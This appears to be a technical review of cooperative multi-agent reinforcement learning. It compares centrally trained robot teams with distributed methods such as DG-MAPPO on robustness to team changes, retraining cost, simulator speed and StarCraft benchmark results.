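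| Method | Coverage: trained sizes | Coverage: larger | Foraging: trained sizes | Foraging: larger | Warehouse: trained sizes | Warehouse: larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPPO, local critic | −57.1 | −103.4 | 6.8 | 8.2 | 2.6 | 6.2 |
| MAPPO, padded critic | −42.5 | −86.1 | 5.6 | 7.9 | 1.1 | 2.8 |
| MAPPO, critic for any team size | −42.0 | −84.4 | 6.8 | 8.4 | 2.3 | 5.7 |
| PC3D | −39.9 | −79.2 | 7.9 | 9.0 | 3.6 | 7.7 |

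Scores depend on the number of agents, so only scores in the same column are comparable. Ten robots can deliver more than two robots can, and ten landmarks are harder to cover than four.

Padding made some tasks harder to learn but did not clearly make the resulting policies more fragile when teams grew beyond their training sizes. If a central critic made policies brittle, padded MAPPO should lose ground to IPPO with larger teams. In the warehouse, IPPO scored 2.4 times as much as MAPPO at the trained sizes and 2.2 times as much with larger teams. In foraging, IPPO's lead shrank from 22 to 4 per cent. MAPPO lost ground only in the coverage task, where its penalty was 26 per cent smaller than IPPO's at the trained sizes and 17 per cent smaller with larger teams.

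Replacing the padded critic with one that accepts any number of agents raised MAPPO's warehouse score for the larger teams from 2.8 to 5.7. PC3D raised it to 7.7 by also changing the actors. Its critic uses attention to summarize the team in a few vectors, then derives a separate summary for each agent. Each actor learns to predict its summary from its local history, and also learns how much to rely on that prediction.

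When Akman and Kucharski removed the step in which the actor learns from the critic's summaries, the warehouse score fell to 6.1, but scores on the other two tasks changed little. The warehouse results varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 1.6 to 3.0 for the larger teams.

The study does not include teams trained only with nine or ten agents, so it shows which method performs best with a larger team but not how close any method comes to the performance of such a specialist team.

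### Losing a teammate during a task

PC3D changes team size only between episodes. According to *A Survey of Progress on Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Open Environment* (2023), many earlier methods for ad hoc teamwork likewise assumed that the number and type of teammates stay constant during a run. That assumption fails if, for example, a robot's battery dies halfway through a shift.

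Büchi, Flageat and colleagues (2026) argue in *Events as Triggers for Behavioral Diversity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that many methods tie a behaviour to an agent's identity, so no other agent takes over when that agent disappears. In their method, all agents share a policy, and a second network slightly adjusts each agent's copy. It recalculates the adjustments only after an event, such as a door opening or a teammate dropping out.

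In one task, an agent must hold down a pressure plate to keep a door open while its teammates pass through, and a teammate must then hold down a second plate on the other side so it can follow. Büchi and colleagues removed the first agent to reach the second plate. In a football task, they removed a player at a random moment. The team recovered in both cases and outperformed competing methods that had lost no agents. Its completion rates also stayed stable when the number of agents differed from training. They could not run that test on HyperMARL, a competing method, because its network cannot accept a different number of agents.

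The second network needs every agent's observations whenever an event occurs, so the method depends on full communication just when something has gone wrong. Büchi and colleagues leave a version that uses only neighbours' information to future work.

A patrolling method called MAGEC comes closer to what Shaik and colleagues want. *Graph Neural Network-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Resilient Distributed Coordination* (2024) reports that it coordinates robots effectively even when some drop out and many messages are lost. The robots pass messages to one another while they work, but Shaik and colleagues classify MAGEC as CTDE because its training is centralized. Centrally trained robots can therefore cope with lost teammates, at least when they are patrolling and can communicate with one another.

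### Different surroundings

Some environments change between episodes, such as *SMACv2* (2022), the randomized StarCraft benchmark discussed earlier. *Variational Offline Multi-agent Skill Discovery* (2024) reports that MAPPO won only about 55 per cent of games on SMACv2 maps with three and five units. This result shows that the benchmark is hard, but not that MAPPO is brittle, because the agents trained on the same random scenarios.

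A team that does well on average may still fail from particular starting positions. *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2026) searched for such positions in teams trained by Q-learning, with either one network for the whole team or a separate network for each agent. Neither version had a central critic, so the comparison concerns parameter sharing. An episode counted as a failure if its reward was more than two standard deviations below the team's average. From random starts, failures were rare, occurring in at most 4.7 per cent of episodes with a shared network and 5.6 per cent with separate ones.

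The researchers then used a genetic algorithm, which begins with 200 random starting positions, keeps the two that lead to the lowest rewards, and combines and alters them to produce the next 200. As a shortcut, they also compared the agents' expected returns. Agents that share a reward should expect about the same return, so if one expects 100 and another expects 20, they may be about to miscoordinate. Calculating this gap takes one pass through each agent's network, and the tester needs to run only the episodes where the gap is large.

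The table gives the highest failure rate from any of their searches on a landmark-covering task. An episode counts as a failure if its reward is as low as in the worst 5 per cent of episodes from random starts, so a search that made no difference would give a failure rate of 5 per cent.

| Agents | One shared network | Separate networks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.7% | 20.3% |
| 3 | 20.7% | 13.0% |
| 4 | 27.2% | 15.0% |
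| 5 | 22.0% | 16.3% |
| 6 | 5.5% | 6.9% |

Shared networks were easier to break with three to five agents, while separate networks were easier to break with two. The search found weak points in both, so averages over random starts can hide failures under either scheme. The shared networks trained for 100 million steps and the separate ones for 100,000, so the table does not isolate the effect of sharing.

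Developers can handle changes in the robots or the physical environment much as they handle changes in partners, by randomizing the dynamics during training. For example, they can give the simulated floor a different friction in every episode, so that the policy has to work across the whole range or infer the current friction from its own history. Büchi and colleagues similarly varied the agents' sensor range, speed and pushing force, and gave each agent its own value as an input. Completion rates stayed largely unchanged, including for values outside the training range.

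The delay experiments by Gao and colleagues, described earlier, are among the few that compare centrally trained policies with agents trained for the harsher conditions. In that comparison, the centrally trained policies lost very little.

### Whether distributed training is less brittle

The experiments in Shaik and colleagues' paper, including those in the appendix, keep each team's members and task fixed, so they do not test what happens when teammates or surroundings change. The communication links change during StarCraft battles as units move, but they change in the same way during training. The agents tested with a shorter communication range also trained with that range, so those tests do not involve changed conditions either.

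There are still reasons to expect some advantage. A robot can learn from messages that a neighbour has stopped or a new one has arrived, which it might not notice with its own sensors alone. DG-MAPPO combines messages by attention, so the network does not need to change when a neighbour is added. Its agents can also keep learning after a change without first reconnecting to a central computer.

Other features, such as its need for a connected network, could make it more brittle. If the earlier line of 50 robots lost the 25th, it would split into groups of 24 and 25 that could not reach each other, although a seven-by-seven grid would stay connected after losing any one robot.

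Unfamiliar partners may be an even greater problem. DG-MAPPO's messages acquire their meaning during training, when the algorithm encourages neighbours to agree on it by averaging their message networks and penalizing differences between their outputs. A robot from another training run has not gone through this process with them, so its messages may be meaningless to the others. A team that relies on learned messages therefore has another convention, like keeping left in the corridor, that unfamiliar partners do not share.

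### An experiment that would settle the question

A fair test would use the same actor network throughout and separately vary the critic, the use of messages after training, and the variety of teams in training. Combining the first two gives four schemes.

| | No messages in use | Messages from neighbours in use |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent has a local critic | Independent learning | Distributed training |
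| Central critic that accepts any number of agents | Ordinary CTDE | CTDE with communication |

Each scheme would train with exactly 10 robots and, separately, with team sizes that vary from 6 to 14. Ten random seeds per setup would make 80 training runs in total. Every robot would have its own actor, since sharing one network would reintroduce central training to the independent learners. A robot that joins later would receive a copy of its nearest teammate's network.

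The researchers would then test each team, without further training, after adding two robots, removing two in the middle of a shift, replacing half of the team with robots from another run, and slowing every robot by a fifth. For the changes in team size and speed, the relevant measure is the loss compared with a team that trained for the new conditions from the start:

$$\text{loss} = \frac{J_{\text{specialist}} - J_{\text{transferred}}}{J_{\text{specialist}}}.$$

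If twelve robots that trained together deliver 60 shelves an hour, and ten of them working with two newcomers deliver 45, the loss is 25 per cent. Mixed teams would be compared with unmixed teams.

If ordinary CTDE lost more performance than independent learning, the central critic would be the cause. If those two lost about the same and both schemes with messages lost less, the advantage would come from communicating during execution, which centralized training also allows. If teams trained at many sizes lost little under every scheme, the main problem would be training with one fixed team.

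In a further stage, all the teams would keep learning for the same number of steps after each change, using the same limited radio links. Distributed training would be most likely to do well here, because the robots could start learning from the new conditions immediately, while a central learner would first have to collect their data.

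## What retraining costs and who can do it

When a change makes a team's old policies unusable, someone has to train new ones. Shaik and colleagues criticize CTDE methods as "costly to retrain". The cost depends mainly on how many steps of experience the team needs and how fast it can collect them.

### Steps of experience

*Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Under Constrained Communications* lists between 2 million and 30 million training steps per StarCraft map for DG-MAPPO, where every agent acts once per step. DG-MAPPO has no central learner, but it still needed this much data. The table compares these figures with the number of steps used to train MAPPO in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning is a Sequence Modeling Problem* (2022), the paper that introduced MAT.

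| Map | Agents | DG-MAPPO (million steps) | MAPPO (million steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3m | 3 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 8m | 8 | 10 | 1 |
| 25m | 25 | 10 | 2 |
| 10m_vs_11m | 10 | 25 | 5 |
| 6h_vs_8z | 6 | 20 | 10 |
| MMM2 | 10 | 30 | 10 |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 8 | 30 | 20 |

Over the ten maps that both papers cover, DG-MAPPO trained for 187 million steps and MAPPO for 65.5 million. Researchers set these budgets in advance, and a team may stop improving long before it reaches the end, so the difference does not prove that distributed training needs about three times as much data. But the figures give no evidence that a team without a central learner could retrain on less data than a team with one.

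Other training budgets are similar. *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative, Multi-Agent Games* (2021) trained MAPPO, IPPO and QMIX on StarCraft until they converged or reached 10 million steps, and *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) still gives a StarCraft baseline 10 million. Some tasks need far more, and the 2021 paper used 25 to 50 million steps for football and up to 10 billion for Hanabi, a cooperative card game.

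### From steps to days

A real team that makes one decision a second would need about 347 days to collect 30 million steps, even without stopping to charge. At ten decisions a second, it would need about 35 days. A simulator that runs 10,000 steps a second collects them in 50 minutes, and one that runs a million steps a second takes 30 seconds.

Simulators reach such speeds by running thousands of copies of a task at once on a graphics processor. *JaxMARL* (2023), a library of tasks and algorithms built this way, includes an imitation of the StarCraft battles called SMAX. On a map with five agents, the original game ran 83 steps a second, while 10,000 copies of SMAX together ran 2.7 million. On the largest map, with 27 agents against 30 enemies, the original ran 27 steps a second and SMAX ran 190,000.

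These figures exclude the time spent on learning. Complete IPPO training runs were at most 31 times faster than with the older software, even though the simulator was over 30,000 times faster. Once simulation is this fast, most of the time goes into updating the networks. Marvi, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) report in *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* that their traffic simulator exceeds a million steps a second, while training runs at about 46,000. Simulation therefore takes roughly 5 per cent of the time. A run of 1.5 billion steps took about nine hours on one graphics processor.

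Papers on two other simulators report how long whole training runs take. In *Multi-Agent Craftax* (2025), Al Omari, Matthews and colleagues trained four agents in a survival game for 250 million steps in 57 minutes. *Assistax* (2025), a set of tasks for robots that assist people, needs about 20 minutes for 40 million steps, compared with about 8.3 hours on an older simulator. In *CAMAR* (2025), Pshenitsyn, Panov and Skrynnik report speeds of up to 100,000 steps a second, measured without learning, for agents that navigate around obstacles and one another.

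| Task | Steps per second | Learning included? | Time for 30 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original StarCraft, 5 agents, one copy | 83 | No | 4.2 days |
| SMAX, 5 agents | 2,700,000 | No | 11 seconds |
| SMAX, 27 agents | 190,000 | No | 2.6 minutes |
| Route finding | 100,000 | No | 5 minutes |
| Survival game, 4 agents | 73,000 | Yes | 7 minutes |
| Traffic | 46,000 | Yes | 11 minutes |
| Assistive robots | 33,000 | Yes | 15 minutes |

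Wiggins and colleagues wrote in 2023 that training in simulation often takes days to months, but their source for this dates from 1996. That estimate can still be true for a slow simulator or a hard task. Al Omari and colleagues trained MAPPO for a billion steps in the survival game, and its agents earned less than 15 per cent of the maximum reward.

Published speeds are also easy to misread. *NetForge RL* (2026), which describes a simulator for training agents to defend computer networks, warns against confusing environment steps with agent-steps, which count each agent separately. Thirty million environment steps with ten robots are 300 million agent-steps, which take five minutes, not 30 seconds, on a simulator that runs a million agent-steps a second.

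### What else retraining needs

Collecting steps is only part of the work. A developer who retrains a team centrally also needs:

- a simulator that matches the changed situation, or recordings of it;
- data from every agent, which a simulator supplies for free but a team in the field has to transmit;
- tests of the new policies;
- a way to send the new policies to the whole team.

The simulator is often the hardest of these, because making it faster can mean leaving out detail. The fast version of NetForge RL runs 250,000 steps a second on a laptop, but it omits parts of the full simulator, such as the text of security alerts. The full simulator runs about 144 steps a second on the same machine. Running 30 million steps takes two minutes on the fast version and 2.4 days on the full one.

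Simulating each robot accurately is not enough either. In *JaxRobotarium*, Jain, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained teams entirely in simulation, then ran them on real robots more than 200 times. Most combinations of task and algorithm performed about as well on the robots. The exceptions included a task in which robots chase a prey that reacts to them. Agents trained with PQN, a recent Q-learning method, caught it 4.4 times per run in simulation but 1.4 times in reality, while QMIX agents went from 0.4 catches in simulation to 3.6 in reality. Small differences in the robots' positions sometimes changed how the prey reacted, and the effects built up over the run.

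Jain and colleagues then added random noise to the agents' actions during training. In a separate set of 15 trials, PQN's catches on real robots rose from 1.6 to 4.7 per run. This fix required almost no extra resources, but they knew to apply it only because they had tested on real robots.

Testing can take longer than training. To be 95 per cent confident that a team fails in fewer than one episode in 100, a developer has to see it complete about 300 episodes without a failure, since 0.99^300 is about 0.05. With ten-minute episodes on real robots, that takes 50 hours. Most tests can run in simulation, but the developer then relies on the simulator for both training and testing.

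Sending out the policies is usually the least demanding part of retraining. The driving policy of Marvi and colleagues has about 780,000 weights, or 3.1 megabytes at four bytes each. Over the 6-megabit-per-second link from the earlier warehouse example, sending a separate policy of that size to each of 50 robots would take three and a half minutes. If the robots share one policy, a single broadcast would take about four seconds.

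### Starting from the old policy

A developer rarely has to train from scratch. Fine-tuning continues training from the old policy, so it needs fewer new steps, as long as the old network, padded where necessary, still fits the new task.

*Post-Training Policy Replication for Strategy-Following Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning across Team Sizes* (2026) measured how much training policy replication saves when team size changes. The researchers trained teams of four agents to collect objects, copied the best policy into every member of a three-agent or five-agent team, and continued training. The five-agent team did better after 5,000 episodes than a comparison team did after 50,000, a 90 per cent reduction in episodes. That figure excludes the original training, which a developer with a working team has already done.

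The MAT paper tested larger changes. It trained agents on eight StarCraft maps for 10 million steps in total, then moved them to six other maps with a small share of the usual data. The table shows percentage win rates on four of those maps after a tenth of the usual data, with full training for comparison.

| New map | MAPPO, fine-tuned | MAT, fine-tuned | MAT, from scratch | MAT, full training |
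|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1c3s5z | 97.5 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 5m_vs_6m | 21.9 | 18.8 | 3.8 | 90.6 |
| 27m_vs_30m | 26.8 | 71.2 | 0.3 | 100 |
| MMM2 | 36.2 | 62.5 | 0.0 | 93.8 |

On the three harder maps, fine-tuning did much better than training from scratch on the same data, but not as well as full training. On the 8m map, both MAPPO and MAT won every game with no new data. How much training a team saves therefore depends on how closely the new situation resembles the old one.

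The same paper includes a test that resembles losing a teammate. Several agents each control one joint of a simulated running robot, and the researchers disabled one joint at a time. With the front foot disabled, MAPPO scored 623 without further training and 2,480 after further training on a tenth of the usual data. On three of the six disabled robots, MAT retrained on a tenth of the data outperformed MAT trained from scratch on all of it. The researchers suggest that the earlier training gave MAT a better starting point and made it less likely to get stuck on a poor solution.

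None of these comparisons isolates the savings for an ordinary CTDE method. The from-scratch runs used only MAT, which needs centralized execution. The comparisons still make a saving of up to 90 per cent plausible, and the next table shows how much that would amount to.

| Where the steps come from | 30 million steps | 3 million steps |
|---|---|---|
| Real team, one decision a second | 347 days | 35 days |
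| Real team, ten decisions a second | 35 days | 3.5 days |
| Detailed simulator, 144 steps a second | 2.4 days | 5.8 hours |
| Simulator, 10,000 steps a second | 50 minutes | 5 minutes |

Fine-tuning matters most to a team with no simulator, but a month of practice is still a long time. Teams that do the same job could shorten it by pooling their data. Twelve warehouses would collect 30 million steps in 29 days, compared with 347 days for one warehouse. However, the learner that gathers their data would be a central learner.

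### Learning on the job

Agents can also keep updating their policies while they work, however they first learned them. In *COHORT* (2026), robots share the work of running large neural networks, and each decides whether to process a task itself or pass it to another robot. The robots start with pretrained policies, and the system uses MAPPO to update them from new experience during operation. Each robot calculates its own reward from delays, missed deadlines and energy use.

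Many teams could not retrain outside the simulator, because their reward can be computed only there. A search robot, for example, cannot tell how many survivors it has missed, whereas a delivery robot can count its deliveries.

*DC-Ada* (2026) addresses teams whose robots have different or damaged sensors but share a policy trained for one standard set. The shared policy stays fixed, and each robot adjusts only a small function that transforms its own observations before they reach the policy. The method suits poor communication links because the robots need to share only the team's total reward, broadcast once per trial run, rather than observations or gradients.

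A single score per run gives little information. Suppose each of ten robots has 20 settings to try, and a run lasts five minutes. Testing one robot at a time takes 200 runs, or about 17 hours. Testing all ten at once takes only 20 runs, but each score reflects the combined effect of ten changes.

Simultaneous updates also bring back non-stationarity during deployment. Suppose a spill closes the left side of the corridor in which two robots always pass on the left. They can now pass only if both keep right. If robot B does so with probability $p_B$, keeping right is worth $p_B$ to robot A, and that value changes with each of B's updates. When each robot keeps right half the time, they pass safely in only one encounter out of four. The other three are harmless in a simulator, but in a warehouse they block the corridor.

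Exploration has a similar drawback. If each of ten robots independently takes a random action 5 per cent of the time, at least one of them does so in about 40 per cent of steps.

Smaller updates make learning steadier but slower. In the 2021 experiments with MAPPO, training got worse when the algorithm reused each batch of experience too often, and the researchers limited reuse to 5 or 10 passes on difficult tasks. They suspect that fewer passes help by limiting how far the policies change at once. This limit is a problem for a team in the field, which has little data and would benefit most from reusing it.

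Local updates also skip joint testing. A developer who retrains centrally can test all the new policies together before installing any of them. If ten robots each change their own policy overnight, they start work in the morning as an untested team. The developer could allow only one robot to update each night, but a full round would then take ten days.

### When retraining is expensive

How often the environment changes matters as much as how long each round of retraining takes. Suppose a warehouse with a good simulator needs about two hours to upload a shift's recordings, an hour to train and 50 hours to test, or 53 hours in total. If the team changes once a quarter, it works with outdated policies for about 2 per cent of the time. If the layout changes every week, the share is about 32 per cent, and if it changes every day, retraining never catches up. Testing takes up nearly all of the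 53 hours, and new policies need testing whether or not they come from a central learner.

For this warehouse, retraining is a serious drawback of CTDE only if the team or layout changes often. In that case, training on varied teams and layouts in advance would be better than retraining faster.

The objection to centralized training is much stronger for off-road or search robots, which may meet terrain that no simulator covers and have connections too poor to collect every robot's data. Even fine-tuning would take them weeks at one decision a second, and central training adds the delay of gathering data and returning policies. Distributed training avoids that delay, but its agents still need as many steps of experience. Shaik and colleagues did not measure how many steps DG-MAPPO needs to recover from a change, and its training budgets on StarCraft give no reason to expect that it needs fewer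 than MAPPO.

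## How well teams learn without a central trainer

Distributed training can speed up a team's recovery from a change only if agents can learn good policies without a central learner. The IPPO results on StarCraft were encouraging, but all the agents in an IPPO team shared one network, so training still had to combine their data centrally. Agents with separate networks need another way to find out how the whole team is doing. Most methods have neighbours exchange numbers during training, and a few have each agent learn alone.

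### Averaging estimates between neighbours

In the 2018 method of Zhang and colleagues, each agent receives its own reward, but the goal is the highest average reward for the team. An agent that learned only from its own reward would ignore how its actions reduce the others' rewards. The agents repeat the method's learning steps after every action.

1. Each agent adjusts the weights $\omega_i$ of its critic to reduce its prediction error, using its own reward.
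2. It updates its actor by comparing the critic's value for the action it took with the average value over its own alternatives, as COMA does.
3. It sends its critic's weights to its neighbours and replaces them with a weighted average of its own and theirs:

$$\omega_i \leftarrow \sum_j c_{ij}\,\omega_j.$$

The first step moves each critic towards its own agent's rewards. The averaging blends these changes, so all the critics gradually come to estimate the value of the team's average reward. The table shows the averaging for three agents in a line that start with the values 0, 3 and 9. Each agent gives each neighbour's value a weight of one third and puts the remaining weight on its own.

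| Round | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 3 | 9 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 2.7 | 4 | 5.3 |

Agents 1 and 3 never communicate directly, but both approach the true average, 4.

Averaging weights produces a common critic only if every critic receives the same input. The critics in this model do, because every agent observes the global state and everyone's actions. Two warehouse robots in different aisles, each with only a local view, would average critics that take different inputs, and the averaged critic might not describe the team's situation.

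*Distributed Value Decomposition Networks with Networked Agents* (2025) describes two more limits. The agents learn from each step as it happens, which uses experience inefficiently, and they may settle on a set of policies that no agent can improve by changing alone, even though a better set exists.

More communication can partly make up for less experience. A separate group, Zhang and colleagues (2021), proved this for a method in which agents also average critic weights and observe the full state. To bring the policies within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of a point where small changes no longer help, the method needs a number of steps proportional to $1/\varepsilon^{2.5}$ if agents exchange weights once per policy update, and to $1/\varepsilon^{2}$ if they exchange them several times. Ignoring constants, a tolerance of 0.01 takes 100,000 steps with one exchange per update and 10,000 with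 several.

Varela, Sardinha and Melo (2025), in *Networked Agents in the Dark*, designed a method called DNA-MARL for agents that observe different things. Its agents average the targets that their critics learn from. After an episode, each agent calculates a target for every step from its own reward and its own next observation,

$$y_i = r_i + \gamma V_i(o'_i),$$

and then exchanges these numbers with its neighbours for several rounds. If three robots in a line calculate 0, 3 and 9 for the same step, the rounds bring all three towards 4. Each robot then trains its critic to predict the team's number from its own observations. With no rounds, the agents are independent learners.

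DNA-MARL trains agents without a central learner. The agents communicate only between training episodes, so once deployed they need no radio link and act on their own observations, as CTDE agents do. A lost message delays their agreement but does not leave an agent without information for its next action, and the averages still converge if links drop out at random. Varela and colleagues report that DNA-MARL outperformed other methods that train without a centre. They assume that no agent joins or leaves the team.

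### How DG-MAPPO learns

*Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Under Constrained Communications* (Shaik, Wang and Smereka, January 2026) describes DG-MAPPO, which uses messages during both training and execution.

1. Every agent turns its observation into a vector $h_i$ and sends it to its neighbours.
2. The agent scores each vector it has, including its own, and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

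$$e_{ij} = q_i^{\top}\,\mathrm{LeakyReLU}\big(W_i\,[h_i \,\|\, h_j]\big), \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(e_{ij})}{\sum_k \exp(e_{ik})}.$$

3. It replaces $h_i$ with the weighted sum $\sum_j \alpha_{ij} h_j$, passed through a simple non-linear function. This completes one hop.
4. The agents repeat steps 1 to 3, now with the new vectors, until they have made $K$ hops.
5. Each agent joins the final vector to its raw observation and gives the result to its own actor and its own critic.
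6. All the agents act and receive a shared or averaged reward.

Here $W_i$ and $q_i$ are weights that agent $i$ trains, $\|$ joins two vectors end to end, and LeakyReLU shrinks negative numbers. If an agent gives its own vector a score of 1 and its two neighbours' vectors scores of 2 and 0, the weights on those vectors are 24, 67 and 9 per cent. Step 5 includes the raw observation because the messages carry little information early in training, and a critic that relied on them alone would give very noisy estimates.

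After collecting a batch of experience, each agent updates its actor and critic as in MAPPO, but using only its own records. It computes the prediction error δ from the common reward and its own critic. Unlike the 2018 method, DG-MAPPO never averages the critics. They learn to estimate the same thing because the agents share a reward and have similar information.

The information is similar only if the messages mean the same thing to every agent, and training encourages this in two ways. Each agent updates its message network on its own data, then averages the network's weights with its neighbours'. It also minimizes a consensus loss, which is the average squared difference between its final vector and each neighbour's, multiplied by 20.

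Shaik and colleagues tested how much the consensus loss and attention weights matter. On 6h_vs_8z, a StarCraft map with six agents, the consensus loss helped a great deal with six hops, moderately with three and slightly with one. Attention weights beat a plain average of the neighbours' vectors on this map at every number of hops. On two maps with ten agents, the plain average matched attention once the number of hops reached half the team's size, but attention was better with one hop.

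### StarCraft win rates

The table gives average win rates in per cent. HAPPO, MAPPO and MAT-Dec train centrally, and their agents then act without communicating. MAT-Dec is a version of MAT with a separate actor for each agent. The last column shows full MAT, whose agents pool their observations while they act. Its figures come from *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning is a Sequence Modeling Problem*, and the DG-MAPPO comparison did not include full MAT.

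| Map | Agents | DG-MAPPO | MAPPO | HAPPO | MAT-Dec | MAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3m | 3 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 8m | 8 | 100.0 | 96.8 | 97.5 | 97.2 | 100.0 |
| MMM | 10 | 100.0 | 95.6 | 81.2 | 98.1 | 100.0 |
| 5m_vs_6m | 5 | 88.7 | 88.2 | 77.5 | 83.1 | 90.6 |
| 8m_vs_9m | 8 | 95.0 | 93.8 | 86.2 | 95.0 | 100.0 |
| 10m_vs_11m | 10 | 100.0 | 96.3 | 87.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
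| 25m | 25 | 95.3 | 100.0 | 95.0 | 86.9 | 100.0 |
| MMM2 | 10 | 98.9 | 81.8 | 88.8 | 91.2 | 93.8 |
| 6h_vs_8z | 6 | 95.0 | 88.4 | 76.2 | 93.8 | 98.8 |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 8 | 91.9 | 84.3 | 82.8 | 85.3 | 96.5 |
| Average | | 96.5 | 92.5 | 87.3 | 93.1 | 98.0 |

DG-MAPPO matched or beat all three CTDE methods on every map except 25m, where MAPPO won every game. Its clearest lead over MAPPO was 17 points on MMM2, a map with several types of unit. So a team can learn to play these maps well without a central critic or shared networks, but it is less clear whether such a team learns better than a centrally trained one.

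The comparison is difficult partly because DG-MAPPO's agents communicate during games and the CTDE agents do not. Full MAT is a closer match because its agents also share information during games, though it trains centrally. It beat DG-MAPPO on five maps, tied on four and lost only on MMM2. It also beat MAT-Dec by about five points on average, because its agents share observations and choose their actions in sequence. DG-MAPPO's average lead over MAPPO is four points, so communication during games could explain all of it.

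The StarCraft comparison is also difficult to interpret because Shaik and colleagues took the strongest published results for the baselines instead of running them. This favours the baselines, but published results for the same method vary widely. For HAPPO, the MAT paper reports win rates of 0.3 per cent on MMM2, 0.6 on 25m and zero on 6h_vs_8z, far below the figures in the table. On 6h_vs_8z, MAPPO won 88.4 per cent of games in the MAT paper, 71.2 per cent in the five runs reported by *MAGIC* (2026), which proposes a different training method, and 9 per cent in an earlier comparison with IPPO. DG-MAPPO's lead of 6.6 points on that map is small compared with these differences.

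DG-MAPPO's lead on MMM2 is more convincing because *MAGIC* reports almost the same figure for MAPPO there, 81.4 per cent. But DG-MAPPO trained on that map for three times as many steps as MAPPO.

The result on 25m shows how much data agents lose when they stop sharing a network. MAPPO trained one shared network on the records of all 25 identical units, which gave it 50 million records in 2 million steps. DG-MAPPO trained for 10 million steps, but each unit's actor and critic learned only from that unit's own 10 million records. DG-MAPPO recovers some of this loss by averaging the message networks, but it does not average the actors and critics.

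Separate networks suit teams whose members differ. Shaik and colleagues also tested DG-MAPPO on a simulated running robot, where each of six agents controls one joint and exchanges messages only with the agents at neighboring joints. They ran the baselines for this task themselves. DG-MAPPO's returns were comparable to those of the CTDE methods with one hop of communication. It learned about as fast as they did with three hops and overtook them with six. It also did about as well as the CTDE methods in a small football task with three attackers against a defender and a goalkeeper. These comparisons are fairer than the StarCraft ones, although here too only DG-MAPPO's agents could communicate.

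### Short range and few hops

A method for poor networks must work when agents cannot reach most of their teammates. Shaik and colleagues shortened the range on two StarCraft maps from 9 units to 4 and trained for 40 million steps. The table gives the win rates as percentages.

| Map | Agents | One hop | Half as many hops as agents | As many hops as agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6h_vs_8z | 6 | 77.1 | 83.7 | 83.8 |
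| MMM2 | 10 | 90.6 | 92.7 | 93.1 |

Most of the benefit came from the first hop. The differences between the columns are no larger than the typical variation between runs (2.6 to 10 points). Even with the most hops, the team scored about 11 points lower on 6h_vs_8z and 6 points lower on MMM2 than it did with the normal sight range. No CTDE method played under the same restriction, so the experiment cannot show whether messages help more when agents see less.

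These networks were not very sparse either. At the end of each game, an agent had on average about half as many neighbours as the team had agents, so one hop reached around five teammates in a team of ten. Good results with one hop on these maps do not show that one hop would be enough in the earlier line of 50 robots, where it reaches at most two.

DG-MAPPO also needs the network to stay connected. Its largest team had 25 agents, which Shaik and colleagues believe is the largest for which a distributed method has matched CTDE. Central critics cause the most trouble in much larger teams, with hundreds of agents.

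### Loss compared with a near-optimal plan

Win rates show which method is ahead but not how far any method is from the best possible result. *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Bhustali, Morato and colleagues, 2026) measured that distance for the maintenance of a four-component system.

Each component has its own agent, which at every step does nothing, inspects the component or repairs it. Components wear from undamaged to badly damaged to failed, and an inspection can give a wrong reading. Repairs cost between 30 and 90, inspections between 3 and 8, and the penalty for a system failure is 750, three times the cost of repairing everything. The system works as long as $k$ of its four components do, so $k = 4$ gives a series system, which fails if any component fails, and $k = 1$ gives a parallel system, which fails only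 if all four do.

The problem is small enough for SARSOP, a planning program that has the exact model and all the observations, to find a nearly optimal central plan. The price of decentralization is the extra cost of the learned policies:

$$\Delta = \frac{C_{\text{learned}} - C^*}{C^*}.$$

In the parallel system, the central plan costs 50.41 and the best decentralized policy costs 53.58, or 6.3 per cent more. Averaged over seven methods, decentralization raised costs by 0.3 per cent in the series system and 10.3 per cent in the parallel one.

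Those averages mix different training schemes. MAPPO, QMIX, VDN and IACC are CTDE methods, and IACC has separate actors and one central critic. The critics in IPPO and IAC receive only local information. DCMAC agents have everyone's information even during execution but still choose their actions separately. The prices below are calculated for each group from the published costs.

| Components that must work | CTDE (4 methods) | Local critics (2 methods) | Full information in use (DCMAC) |
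|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 4 (series) | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| 3 of 4 | 1.9% | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| 2 of 4 | 6.0% | 5.6% | 4.2% |
| 1 of 4 (parallel) | 10.4% | 11.7% | 6.8% |

The kind of system affects performance much more than the training scheme does. All three groups do almost perfectly in the series system and do worse as the system gains spare components.

Two pairs of methods isolate the effect of the critic more closely. In the parallel system, MAPPO's shortfall was 7.4 per cent and IPPO's was 8.6, but when two components were required, MAPPO's was 6.8 and IPPO's was 5.3. IACC and IAC had similar shortfalls with two components required (5.6 and 5.8 per cent), but in the parallel system IACC's was 6.3 and IAC's was 14.9. This was the only one of the four comparisons in which a central critic helped substantially. IAC learns from stored experience, and Bhustali and colleagues suggest that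 poor episodes can dominate its store when agents rarely find good actions.

The costs come from the best of ten training runs for each method, so they show what a method can achieve rather than what to expect from a single run. IPPO and IAC shared networks across agents, which makes them CTDE in Amato's sense. The study included no method in which neighbours exchange messages.

Spare components make coordination harder because the right action for one depends on what the others do. Bhustali and colleagues analyse this with a small game in which two components have failed. The table uses a repair cost of 10 and a failure penalty of 100.

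| Choices | Parallel: one must work | Series: both must work |
|---|---|---|
| Neither repairs | −100 | −100 |
| Only one repairs | −10 | −110 |
| Both repair | −20 | −20 |

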